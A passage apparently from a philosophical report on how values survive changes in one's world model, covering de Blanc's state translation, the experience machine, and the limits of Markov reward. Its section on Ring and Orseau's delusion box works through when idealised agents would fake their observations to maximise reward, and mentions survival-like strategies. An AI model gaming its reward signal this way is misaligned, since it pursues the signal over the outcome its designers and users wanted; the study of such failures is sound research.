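To find φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave and ignores the names of their states. He translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts. He applies the same test in the other direction, and he also wants a state and its translation to predict the same observations. A program then searches for the pair of translations, one each way, with the smallest total error.

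In his test case, the agent models its world as a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

We can find most of the translation by hand. The two ends of the new corridor look like the two ends of the old one, so new cell 1 becomes old cell 1 and new cell 5 becomes old cell 4. New cell 2 becomes old cell 2, because both are middle cells where a step left leads to the left end, and no other old middle cell is like that. By the same reasoning, new cell 4 becomes old cell 3.

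New cell 3 has no exact counterpart. If we translate it as old cell 2, the old model rightly predicts that a step right leads to another middle cell, but wrongly predicts that a step left leads to the end. If we translate it as old cell 3, the old model wrongly predicts that a step right leads to the end. De Blanc's program divided new cell 3 almost evenly between the two, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The table gives the resulting utilities for his goal and for a different goal, under which each old cell is worth 1 more than the cell to its left.

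| New cell | Translation | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

φ maps new states to old ones, so an old state with no counterpart drops out. If nothing in Bob's new physics translates as "Bob rides a dinosaur", no new state inherits the 1,000 he assigned to the ride, while cake and soup keep their values of 3 and 2. This result matches the view of those who said that his desire stands but ranks nothing real. But if the new physics allows for a man in the Cretaceous with Bob's memories, and this translates half as "Bob rides" and half as "a stranger rides", which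 is worth 0 to Bob, then he should value it at 500. It is hard to see where the half would come from, because De Blanc judges translations by their predictions, and Bob can predict everything the man will do without knowing whether the man is himself.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. He also mentions that defining an agent's goal by what it senses would avoid the problem, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and what it senses is only a proxy for those effects. Bob rejects the imitation ride for much the same reason.

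### Rescuing a value

People may face the same problem. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house, with a utility function defined over everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function takes objects like coins as input but now receives lists of particles.

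Dai thinks that human values are also about everyday things, mainly ourselves, other people and inert matter, none of which is basic in physics. We don't crash, because we keep the everyday picture and consult physics for particular purposes. We therefore never have to decide which movements of particles are pain and which make up ourselves. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it will keep working if people can copy themselves or merge with one another. Bob faces a small version of this problem, since he has to decide what makes a later person him.

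The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more hopeful. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. He imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them despair, because there is "really" no heat. Yudkowsky replies that the heat is still in the warm water and has turned out to have parts. Those who despair do so because they have decided that only irreducible heat is worth caring about, not because they have discovered anything further about the water.

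He admits that coherence doesn't settle the matter, because someone who stops caring about warmth altogether is as consistent as someone who goes on valuing it as motion. He addresses his argument to people who are still undecided, and expects them to find it more sensible to keep the value. He suggests they work out what keeping it would involve by asking what they would care about if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset by it.

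This is persuasive about heat but less so about Bob. Heat exists, even if it isn't fundamental, whereas under Bob's new physics a later self in the past does not exist at all. One of Dai's readers pointed out that things that aren't real are much harder to deal with than things that merely aren't fundamental.

Yudkowsky has a separate suggestion for values that grew out of a false theory. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. If some of them had come to value caloric, they could go back to their original liking for warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the most similar thing that exists, perhaps electricity. Bob could likewise go back to whatever drew him to dinosaurs as a boy. If it was their size, elephants may satisfy him. But he may find that he always wanted to have been there, in which case going back doesn't help. It also isn't clear whether he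 would still have longed to see a living dinosaur today if he had always known the physics, or whether he might have taken up a different interest, such as sailing.

### When several translations fit

Even when a value can be rescued, there may be more than one way to do it. Yudkowsky's example is a people who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single thing, and then found out that they are different. They could go on valuing both or keep only one. The twins have a similar choice. They can blow out their candles at the same moment as measured from Earth, from Mars or from the Sun, and nothing in physics makes one of these the right choice. In their case the choice hardly matters, because the options differ by a fraction of a second and any of them gives the twins nearly everything they wanted.

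In other cases it matters a great deal. Suppose an agent's goal is for a coin in a sealed box to show heads. Pressing a button turns the coin over, and nobody can ever look inside. A new theory replaces the coin with a system that has two states, A and B, and the button switches between them. We could translate A as heads and B as tails, or the other way round. Both translations pass de Blanc's test with no error at all, and they give the agent opposite goals. His program would return whichever it happened to reach first. (It did find several different solutions for the corridor, and he reports the best of ten runs.)

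*Natural Latents* (2025) sets out conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Roughly, a concept must account for what different pieces of evidence have in common, and any one of those pieces must be enough to work it out. The temperature of a bath is an example, since a thermometer at either end will measure it. Minds with very different theories are therefore likely to share something close to that concept. The coin in the box fails the test because there is no evidence about it. The result is encouraging for values about ordinary observable things, but it doesn't help much with the question of which person in the Cretaceous would be Bob. Even a perfect translation of a concept also leaves open whether to go on caring about what it describes.

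Dai suspects that there may be no acceptable translation for human values. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and so would want a principled scheme, but evolution put our picture of the world together too haphazardly for one to be likely. A reader replied that the problem is too many solutions rather than none. That better describes the twins' position, and it would be odd for them to give up on the candles because they couldn't decide between two clocks. The coin is different, since an arbitrary choice there is as likely to reverse the goal as to preserve it. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, complains that writers on this subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want, which is a valid criticism of the heat and corridor examples.

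### From one value to all of them

The person who made up Bob's story was mainly worried that if better understanding could remove one desire that had seemed to make sense, it might remove them all. The argument can be written as the following induction.

1. Bob's desire seemed to him to make sense, and it dissolved when he understood the world better.
2. Other things that people value also seem to them to make sense, and people still understand the world imperfectly.
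3. So those values would probably dissolve too if people understood the world better.

A single case is weak evidence, and it leaves out the values that have survived. Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how much this matters. If k out of n cases have turned out a certain way, the rule puts the chance that the next one will too at (k + 1)/(n + 2). If Bob counts only the value that dissolved, the chance that the next one will dissolve is 2/3. If he also counts the nineteen other things he cares about that survived the same physics course, it is 2/22, or about 9%. Even this treats all his values as equally at risk, when a desire that depends on a view about time travel is surely more at risk than a desire not to be in pain.

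A pessimist can reply that those nineteen values have passed only easy tests. Laudan, who proposed the rule against unattainable goals, made a similar, well-known argument that many successful past scientific theories turned out to be false, so the success of our present theories is poor evidence that they are true. A common answer is that scientists often went on talking about the same things, such as heat, while their theories of them changed. Yudkowsky in effect makes the same point about values.

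*Which values are stable under ontology* gives the pessimist a reason to expect values to fail. It argues that human values began as rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, and that such rules use messy concepts that tend not to survive closer study. For example, someone may disapprove of betting and then realise that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. One reader answered that betting still differs from buying groceries because it involves high risk for high reward. This seems right, and it shows how a value can survive the discovery that its concept has no sharp boundary. Another reader suggested that real values always survive, and that perhaps this is what makes them real. But if that is true by definition, it is no comfort, because we still wouldn't know how many of the things we care about are real values.

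*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes from physics that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that seems both definable and desirable. It may not even be clear what "the end of time" means, so a goal about how things finally turn out could be undefined. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to write down one goal for the whole future of life, but most human desires are about a few people over the next few decades, so they don't need a well-defined end of time.

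Some people have already experienced something like the general collapse the argument predicts. One participant in the 2013 discussion had stopped believing in God and in a true morality "written in the sky". His values hardly changed, except that he stopped thinking homosexuality was wrong, a view he had accepted on authority. Another person, replying to Dai, described being depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning, then recovering and caring about things as much as before.

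These reports are some evidence, but they come from people who recovered and are describing their past values from memory. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, a reference entry on the forum where Dai wrote, gives loss of faith as a clear human example of such a crisis, but Dai disagrees. He argues that a world of people and matter is much the same as a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods is zero, and is nothing like a world of particles. If he is right, surviving a loss of faith shows only that values can survive a fairly small change. The example still shows which values are most at risk, because the former believer lost the one that rested on authority.

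Another reply is that values were never conclusions in the first place. As one participant put it, he did not understand his way into having terminal values, so better understanding cannot refute them, any more than it could refute his height. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a desire must fall when a belief does. But a desire can lose its object without ever having been a conclusion. A child who loves Father Christmas did not infer the love from anything, and there is still nobody for her to love. Bob's desire may not have rested on an inference either. (Some participants answered instead that the reward they feel when they get what they want shows that their values are in order, which depends on what felt reward is evidence of.)

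So the induction gives Bob a reason to reconsider desires that depend on a doubtful theory, such as a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. It gives him very little reason to expect that his concern for his friends will turn out to make no sense. If all his desires turned out to make no sense, he could not use decision theory to choose what to do.

### Bob's better-informed self

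Yudkowsky holds that what people ought to want depends on what they would want if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates this with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no orange juice but do find lemonade, and you bring her that because you think she would ask for it if she knew what was there.

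Applying this to Bob seems to produce a man who knows the physics and has given up on time travel. The original Bob would not want to become that man. Do the informed man's desires still represent Bob's?

The answer depends partly on what the informed Bob has given up. If he has only stopped working on the machine and would still rather have the ride than not, he and Bob hardly disagree. If he no longer cares about the ride, we need to know why. Arbital distinguishes learning something from taking a pill that changes what one thinks is right. A pill that made someone want to commit murder would not make murder right. Bob took no such pill. He learned physics, but he learned from it only that there could be no ride. The informed Bob may have realised that he had misdescribed what he wanted, which is a mistake Bob would want corrected. Or he may just have grown tired of wanting something hopeless,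 which gives Bob no information about whether the ride was worth wanting.

Bob's reluctance is weak evidence on its own. Yudkowsky mentions that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled at how little later generations would think of a glorious death in battle, yet few people now believe that their reaction would have proved those generations wrong. In the discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology*, one reader argued that a committed believer would not accept his future unbelieving self as an heir and would see the change as something like death. Another replied that religions encourage believers to think this, and that the unbeliever, looking back, may deny that the change was anything like death.

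Peter Railton's version of the idea, which Arbital lists among its forerunners, makes Bob's reluctance less of a problem. Railton asks what the informed person would want his actual self to want, rather than what he would want for himself. Bob can then treat the informed Bob as an adviser without wishing to be like him, just as a patient can take a doctor's advice without wanting to be a doctor. The informed Bob might tell him to spend more time with elephants, or to keep the daydream, since it does no harm.

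There may also be more than one informed version of Bob. Yudkowsky leaves open whether to work from a person's considered theories or only from the feelings underneath them. One Bob could start from his theory of what makes someone the same person, revise it to allow for jumps in time, and still long for the ride. Another could start from a boy's delight in enormous animals and be happy at the zoo. Both would know the same facts, so more physics would not show which of them to listen to. This difficulty doesn't arise with the lemonade because we can guess that the friend was thirsty, whereas Bob himself may not know what desire lay behind his wish for the ride.

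## Outcomes that no experience or reward signal could register

Suppose Bob decides that he always wanted to really be among living dinosaurs. No experience could confirm that he had got what he wanted. A good enough simulation would give him the sight and smell of the animal and a vivid memory of the ride, and he could not tell from these that he had never left the building. The same difficulty arises for ordinary desires that can be fulfilled. If a woman wants her husband to love her, a skilful enough liar could give her all the experiences that a loving husband would.

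People and learning programs both rely on signals, such as pleasure or numerical rewards, to tell how things are going. A signal can fail to track what someone wants because the outcome doesn't affect the signal, because she could get the signal without the outcome, or because she ranks outcomes in a way that no signal of that kind could match. In each case, one could fault either the desire or the signal.

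### The experience machine

Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether people want anything besides experiences. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, you would not remember plugging in. In his 1974 version you plug in for two years at a time, and in his 1989 version for life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated people's refusal to plug in as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

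Most people do refuse. Weijers put the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). But they may have had reasons that Nozick meant to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would break down.

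They may also have preferred whatever life they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by telling participants that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version they would wake up in a maximum-security prison if they left, and only 3 of 24 chose to leave. This result is weak evidence of how much people value reality, since almost anyone would give up a good deal to stay out of prison. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence people's answers.

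Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students to judge for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. A small majority, 55%, now chose the machine. In an earlier pair of surveys, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought a stranger should connect when his past was divided between the machine and reality, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when it was not. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Weijers concludes that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

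These results weaken the argument against hedonism, but they do much less to show that people want only experiences. Some of Weijers's students refused to plug in because they had responsibilities to others. Their answer distracts from the question of what makes a life good for the person living it, and Nozick tried to rule it out by letting everyone plug in, but it does help to show what people want. A mother who refuses because her son depends on her wants him to be looked after, and the machine would only make her believe that he was. *Experience machine experiments* reports a similar suggestion by Basil Smith, that people may be rational to stay where they are because they want to keep their existing relationships. Even status quo bias, though perhaps not sensible, is a preference for something other than the best available experiences.

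Roger Crisp's version avoids the choice about plugging in by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important discoveries. In the other, a machine makes it seem to her that she does. Most people apparently think the real life is better. When Rowland tested a version of this in 2017, more than 90% of participants said that a stranger should choose the life in touch with reality, but they could not answer that the lives were equally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that moral considerations affect the comparison, because only the real novelist contributes anything to the world. They may be right about well-being, but the machine would still not satisfy someone's desire to contribute to the world.

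People also seem to mind changes to their feelings less than changes to their contact with the world. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants accepted an experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasure without altering what they perceived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the two directly, since a pill is more familiar than a machine and the pill question is no longer about reality. Still, we would expect this result if many people want their experiences to be of something real.

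### Undiscovered betrayals and distant cures

Even without an experience machine, deception can make an unsatisfied desire feel satisfied. Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His life feels the same to him as it would if they were sincere. In this report's terms, he has the felt satisfaction of being loved, but his desire to be loved is never satisfied.

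Whether the businessman is harmed by a deception he never discovers is a separate question from what he wants. Weijers has found that people who are not philosophers often answer questions about such harm inconsistently. They say confidently whether an event you never experience can affect how well your life goes, then contradict themselves when he asks about someone insulted behind his back. To see what the businessman wants, suppose he could choose between two futures. In one, his family loves him, but a misunderstanding convinces him that they don't. In the other, they despise him and he never finds out. If he would choose to be loved and miserable, he wants their love and not just the belief that he has it. If he would choose the comfortable deception, perhaps the belief was what mattered to him. Either choice seems intelligible, and neither involves a mistake about what he will feel.

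An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes even more clearly between satisfying a desire and benefiting the person who has it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting her to be cured. She recovers, but he never learns of it. Parfit thinks it implausible that her recovery makes his life go better. He therefore doubts the theory that fulfilling any of a person's desires makes their life go better, and considers restricting it to desires about the person's own life.

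The example is a problem for a theory of well-being, but it gives no reason to think Parfit was wrong to want the cure. He wanted it for the stranger's sake, and the stranger was cured. If a desire were pointless whenever the person would neither enjoy its satisfaction nor learn of it, it would be pointless to care what happens to most strangers, or to one's grandchildren after one's death.

### Goals whose attainment nobody could recognise

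Laudan argues that it is irrational to adopt unattainable goals. In a passage that Cíntora quotes, he says the same of "a goal whose realization we could not recognize even if we had achieved it". He calls such goals epistemically utopian. People may be able to define such a goal clearly, and even attain it, but they have no criterion for telling when they have done so. His main example is truth, in the sense of correspondence to the facts. Scientists can say what it would be for a theory to be true, but they cannot compare the theory with the facts except through their evidence.

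The objection has some force, because we usually get better at things by seeing how we did. An archer who never finds out where her arrows land will not improve. It would also be odd to organise a laboratory around a goal if nobody could say what would count as progress.

Cíntora replies that we do have fallible criteria for truth. A failed prediction suggests that a theory is false, and agreement among independent investigators suggests that it may be true. He complains that Laudan never explains whether a criterion has to be infallible, command agreement from every scientist, or merely show whether we are getting closer. If it has to be infallible, almost no goal would pass, since a doctor can be wrong even about whether a patient has recovered. Cíntora adds that we can pursue an obscure aim by ruling out what it is not, as a person might find out what she wants from a career by leaving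 several jobs. *Epistemic Values in Science* also calls this part of Laudan's theory very controversial.

Evidence can also be indirect in a way that matters more for ordinary desires. Suppose a woman wants to save children from malaria and can pay for nets for 1,000 of them. Trials elsewhere found that 25 in every 1,000 children died each year without nets and 20 in every 1,000 with them. She can expect her gift to save about five lives a year, but neither she nor the children and their parents will ever know whose, because observing a healthy child can't show that he would otherwise have died. Although her gift's success is nearly impossible to recognise in any single case, the trials give her good evidence for preferring nets to a charity that would save two lives for the same money.

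Laudan has a stronger case when there is no evidence at all. The agent in the previous section wanted a coin in a sealed box to show heads, and could turn the coin over by pressing a button but never look inside. If its credence in heads is 0.5, pressing the button and leaving it alone are equally good, so the goal gives it no reason to choose either. Very little evidence is needed to change this. If someone who saw the coin go into the box says that it was probably tails up, and the agent's credence in heads falls to 0.1, pressing the button raises the chance of heads to 0.9. The agent should press it, although it will never learn whether it succeeded. Even without any evidence, the agent can coherently prefer heads, though like Bob in the café, it has nothing useful to do about it.

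### Getting the signal without the outcome

The problem Nozick's machine poses for people who can say what they care about also arises for learning agents whose designers have specified their aims exactly. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider idealised agents that have unlimited computing power and choose the actions that maximise their expected utility. Between each agent and the world is a "delusion box". The box at first passes the agent's observations through unaltered, but the agent can program it to output anything instead.

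Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that a goal has been met | Yes, to produce the right observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
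| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

The calculation for the reinforcement-learning agent is short. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's credence that the box exists and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p × 1, because the agent will receive the full reward if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even if we generously assume that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

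p > 1/(2 − r).

The agent will use the box by the time its credence passes two thirds if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, or about 91% if honest work brings 0.9. An agent that explores can become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent fakes its observations even more readily, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world and three to fake the observations. Faking is then worth about p/2³ and reaching the goal in the world 1/2¹⁰, so the agent fakes the observations once p exceeds 1/128.

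The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it gains most from observations that rule out many possible environments. If it programs the box, it sees only what it has already decided to see, and it learns nothing more about the world behind the box. (Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these results and not complete proofs.)

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive other information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace all their observations, and so blind themselves. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter an agent's program. Under some conditions, the best strategy for a reinforcement-learning agent in such an environment is the same as for an agent that seeks only to survive, because the delusion box supplies full reward as long as the agent's program remains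 intact.

The three agents deceive themselves only relative to the goal that their designers had in mind. An agent that maximises the reward it observes gets what it maximises. Even the "goal" of the goal-seeking agent is a pattern of observations, so producing the pattern achieves it. The designers wanted the agents to change the world, but the goals they specified were only about the agents' input. If Bob wanted only the experiences of the ride, he would be like these agents and would have no reason to refuse the simulation.

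### Scoring the world instead of the input

One remedy is to make the agent's utility depend on the state of the world as the agent infers it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, divides the calculation into two steps. First the agent uses its history of actions and observations to learn a model of its environment. Then it computes utility from what the model implies about the environment, including parts that the agent can't see. If h is a history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of h is

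u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z),

where P(z | h) is the probability of z given h and the sum runs over every z that the model allows.

Hibbard takes the idea from his concern for his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but because he can't hear them either, he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He judges how they are doing from his picture of the world, without any pleasant sight or sound of them.

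Suppose someone offers him a headset that shows contented dogs for ever. A score based on what he sees would favour wearing it, but a model-based score would not, because his model includes the headset and he knows it would show contented dogs whatever happened to the real ones. He might put the chance that his dogs are well at 0.6 if he wears the headset and stops looking after them, and at 0.95 if he keeps watching and feeding them. If the utility is 1 when they are well and 0 otherwise, he should refuse the headset because refusing has the higher expected utility.

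In Hibbard's first example, an agent earns utility by matching its action to the position of a switch that it can't see. It can see two other switches, and all three follow a pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. The agent can also overwrite its observations, but it would then lose track of the hidden switch, and after a hundred steps without looking its best guess would be right only about 66% of the time. So it has reason to keep looking, but only because the pattern can break. Hibbard notes that if the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe anything. Deluding itself would then make no difference to its utility.

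Hibbard presents examples and not a general proof, and his method needs some prior knowledge of the environment. The designer has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model, for instance by saying that John Smith should be healthy. The agent must then find something in the model that fits the description. If nothing fits, it fails, or it goes on learning in the hope that something will. De Blanc's agents face a similar difficulty when they replace one model with another. (Hibbard also argues that, under certain assumptions, agents like his would not choose to change their own utility functions.)

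A model can also be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He points out that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion. An agent may also never notice the error. Kagan's businessman cares about his family's love and judges by his picture of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but others have falsified the evidence he based it on. He therefore rates his life highly even though his desire for their love is unsatisfied.

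So a model-based score removes a motive for self-deception, but a person who uses one can still be deceived, because the score is still a signal and is only as accurate as the inference behind it. The businessman wants his family to love him, and no score he could compute is the same thing as their love.

### Preferences that a reward cannot express

Even a reward signal that nobody could fake might be the wrong kind for some goals. Research on reinforcement learning usually assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test this for the standard kind of reward, called Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action taken in it and perhaps the next state, and not on anything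 earlier. They prove that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks.

One of their examples works like a canteen where a program chooses a man's lunch and supper, and each meal is either soup or curry. Lunch and supper alternate regardless of what the program serves. The man is equally happy with soup then curry or curry then soup, and prefers both to having the same dish twice.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 5 for soup at lunch, 5 for curry at supper, and nothing for other choices. The totals for one day are as follows.

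| Lunch, then supper | Does he want it? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, curry | Yes | 10 |
| Curry, soup | Yes | 0 |
| Soup, soup | No | 5 |
| Curry, curry | No | 5 |

One of the menus he wants comes top, but the other comes last. No other choice of rewards would solve this, and the proof takes only a few lines. Call the dishes a and b. Let L(x) be the reward for serving x at lunch and S(y) the reward for serving y at supper. Each reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor of γ per meal, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the program serves x at every lunch and y at every supper, starting with lunch, the total value is

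V(x, y) = L(x) + γS(y) + γ²L(x) + γ³S(y) + … = (L(x) + γS(y))/(1 − γ²).

The value is thus the sum of a part that depends only on lunch and a part that depends only on supper. Adding the values of the two menus he wants counts each dish once at lunch and once at supper. So does adding the values of the two he doesn't want. Therefore

V(a, b) + V(b, a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b).

If both wanted menus were worth more than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right. It never is, so no reward of this kind can rank the menus as the man does.

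The same equation shows that a reward sometimes captures part of a preference. Suppose the man would accept anything except curry twice. A reward of 1 for each soup gives a total of 2 for soup twice, 1 for one of each in either order, and 0 for curry twice, so every acceptable menu ranks above the unacceptable one. But if he is indifferent between the three acceptable menus, no reward can match his preference, because if those three have the same value, the equation gives curry twice that value too.

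Abel and colleagues prove similar results for other ways of describing a task, including rankings of whole sequences of states and actions. One simple task that no reward captures is to move always in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. For some tasks, changing the discount factor γ or how actions lead from one state to another doesn't help. They also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward when one exists and for showing when none does. They applied it to 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviour at a time, in environments with only a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, no reward captured some of the sets, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases. Failures were more common when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another, as the two wanted menus do.

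### What would have happened

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples concerns what an agent would do in a state that it never reaches. Two policies that differ only there lead to exactly the same events, so they earn the same reward from the start, and no reward can rank one above the other. Such a difference can still matter to someone. A woman may want a friend who would stand by her if she lost everything. If she never loses anything, a loyal friend and a fair-weather friend may treat her identically all her life, but she still wants the loyal one.

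*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this kind of preference more systematically. A modal task concerns what could happen as well as what does. For example, a caver may want to be able to get back to the surface at every point of her trip, whether or not she turns back. A designer who knows the cave can assign a low reward to every chamber with no way out, but the reward will be wrong if a rockfall blocks a different passage, even though the caver still wants the same thing.

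Skalse and Abate also consider tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve an attitude to risk. A cook might judge a meal by its worst course, so a better pudding adds nothing if the soup is bad. A cautious saver might prefer £10 for certain to an even chance of £20 or nothing. If the reward is the number of pounds, both options have an expected total of 10. To reflect her caution, the reward for each further pound would have to depend on how many she already had. Abel and colleagues found at least one inexpressible case for each type of task they studied, whereas Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in each of their three classes.

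A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the states were badly chosen. If the state in the canteen includes the previous dish, the designer can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 whenever the next dish is different. Including the saver's balance in the state solves her problem too. This is a good reply, and it shows that the theorems are about a particular kind of reward. But a program that must keep track of more of the past has more to learn. With two dishes, there are over a million possible histories after twenty meals. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one reason for not letting rewards depend on the whole history.

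But the reply changes the signal and leaves the desire as it was. The man in the canteen had a coherent preference all along, which we can represent by giving each menu he wants a utility of 1 and each of the others 0. It would be strange to tell him to stop wanting variety when he only needs a program that remembers what he had for lunch. Bob's circular preferences among the dinosaurs were different, because no assignment of numbers could represent them, however much of the past it took into account. Bob would have to change his mind about at least one of the animals.

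## What felt reward shows about a desire, and what it does to it

People also treat the feeling of reward as a sign that a desire was sensible. One participant in the 2013 discussion of Bob used this to answer the worry that all our values might dissolve as we learn more. If you want chocolate and then eat some, the taste shows that it wasn't futile to want it. The participant thought that the reward we feel on getting what we want makes us think our desires don't rest on a misunderstanding. So it is a good bet to keep wanting what has brought rewards before, even if we are less sure about other desires, such as going back in time.

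### Feeling satisfied as evidence

A feeling is evidence for a claim only if we would be more likely to have it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a woman's credence that her husband loves her is 0.7. She is 90% likely to feel loved if he loves her. If he doesn't, he is such a good liar that she is still 90% likely to feel loved. By Bayes' rule, her credence after feeling loved should be

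(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.7,

which is where it started. If he were a poor liar, and she had only a 30% chance of feeling loved without being loved, her credence would rise to 0.875. So how much her feeling shows depends on how easily something else could have caused it.

Chocolate is a special case because the woman wants the taste itself, and she can hardly enjoy the taste without having it. Suppose she has a 90% chance of feeling this pleasure if she is tasting chocolate and a 1% chance if she isn't. If her credence that she has got what she wanted starts at 0.5, feeling the pleasure raises it to about 0.99. The argument also works for another participant, who said that his only terminal value was his own happiness and that he knew it existed because he had experienced it. But if the woman wants chocolate that no child was forced to harvest, she can't learn from the taste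 whether she has it.

Even if a feeling did show that a desire had come true, the participant wanted it to show that the desire makes sense, which is a different claim. The twins want to blow out their candles at the same absolute moment. If they have never heard of relativity, they will be delighted when their clocks agree, exactly as they would be if absolute simultaneity existed, so their delight is no evidence that it does. Good evidence that Bob had ridden a dinosaur would show that his desire makes sense, since anything that has happened is possible, but he would need that evidence whether or not he enjoyed the ride.

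The lack of a reward shows just as little about whether the ride is worth wanting. If nobody can travel to the Cretaceous, Bob will never enjoy riding a dinosaur there, whether the ride would have been good or bad. So he shouldn't think less of the ride because it has never rewarded him. The participant's bet is sensible as advice about enjoyment, because what pleased us before will probably please us again. But it unfairly favours desires for experiences when it is used to sort sound desires from confused ones.

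Felt satisfaction can be better evidence of *what* someone wants. Suppose Bob is unsure whether he fundamentally wants to be close to very large animals or will accept only a dinosaur, and gives each a credence of 0.5. He spends a week with elephants and comes home content, no longer thinking about dinosaurs. If this was 80% likely given that he wanted large animals and 20% likely given that he would accept only a dinosaur, he should now be 80% confident that he wanted large animals. He could still be wrong, because the week may have cheered him up without affecting the desire, as a holiday can cheer up someone who is grieving.

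### Desire as part of the reward system

Some theories connect desire and reward more closely, by treating a desire as a state of the system that learns from reward. Schroeder, who devised the case of the student and pi, holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Whatever triggers this kind of learning counts as a reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder reaches this odd-sounding conclusion from neuroscience rather than from the ordinary meaning of "desire". He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that we associate with desire.

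Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains how Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly developed this view. The reward system continuously calculates how much reward the organism is getting and how much it can expect next, then subtracts the expected amount from the actual amount. A positive difference strengthens whatever led to the reward, and a negative one weakens it. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, who is learning to dance, steps back as his partner steps forward, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, her smile counts as a reward, and he wanted it or something it stands for, such as her approval.

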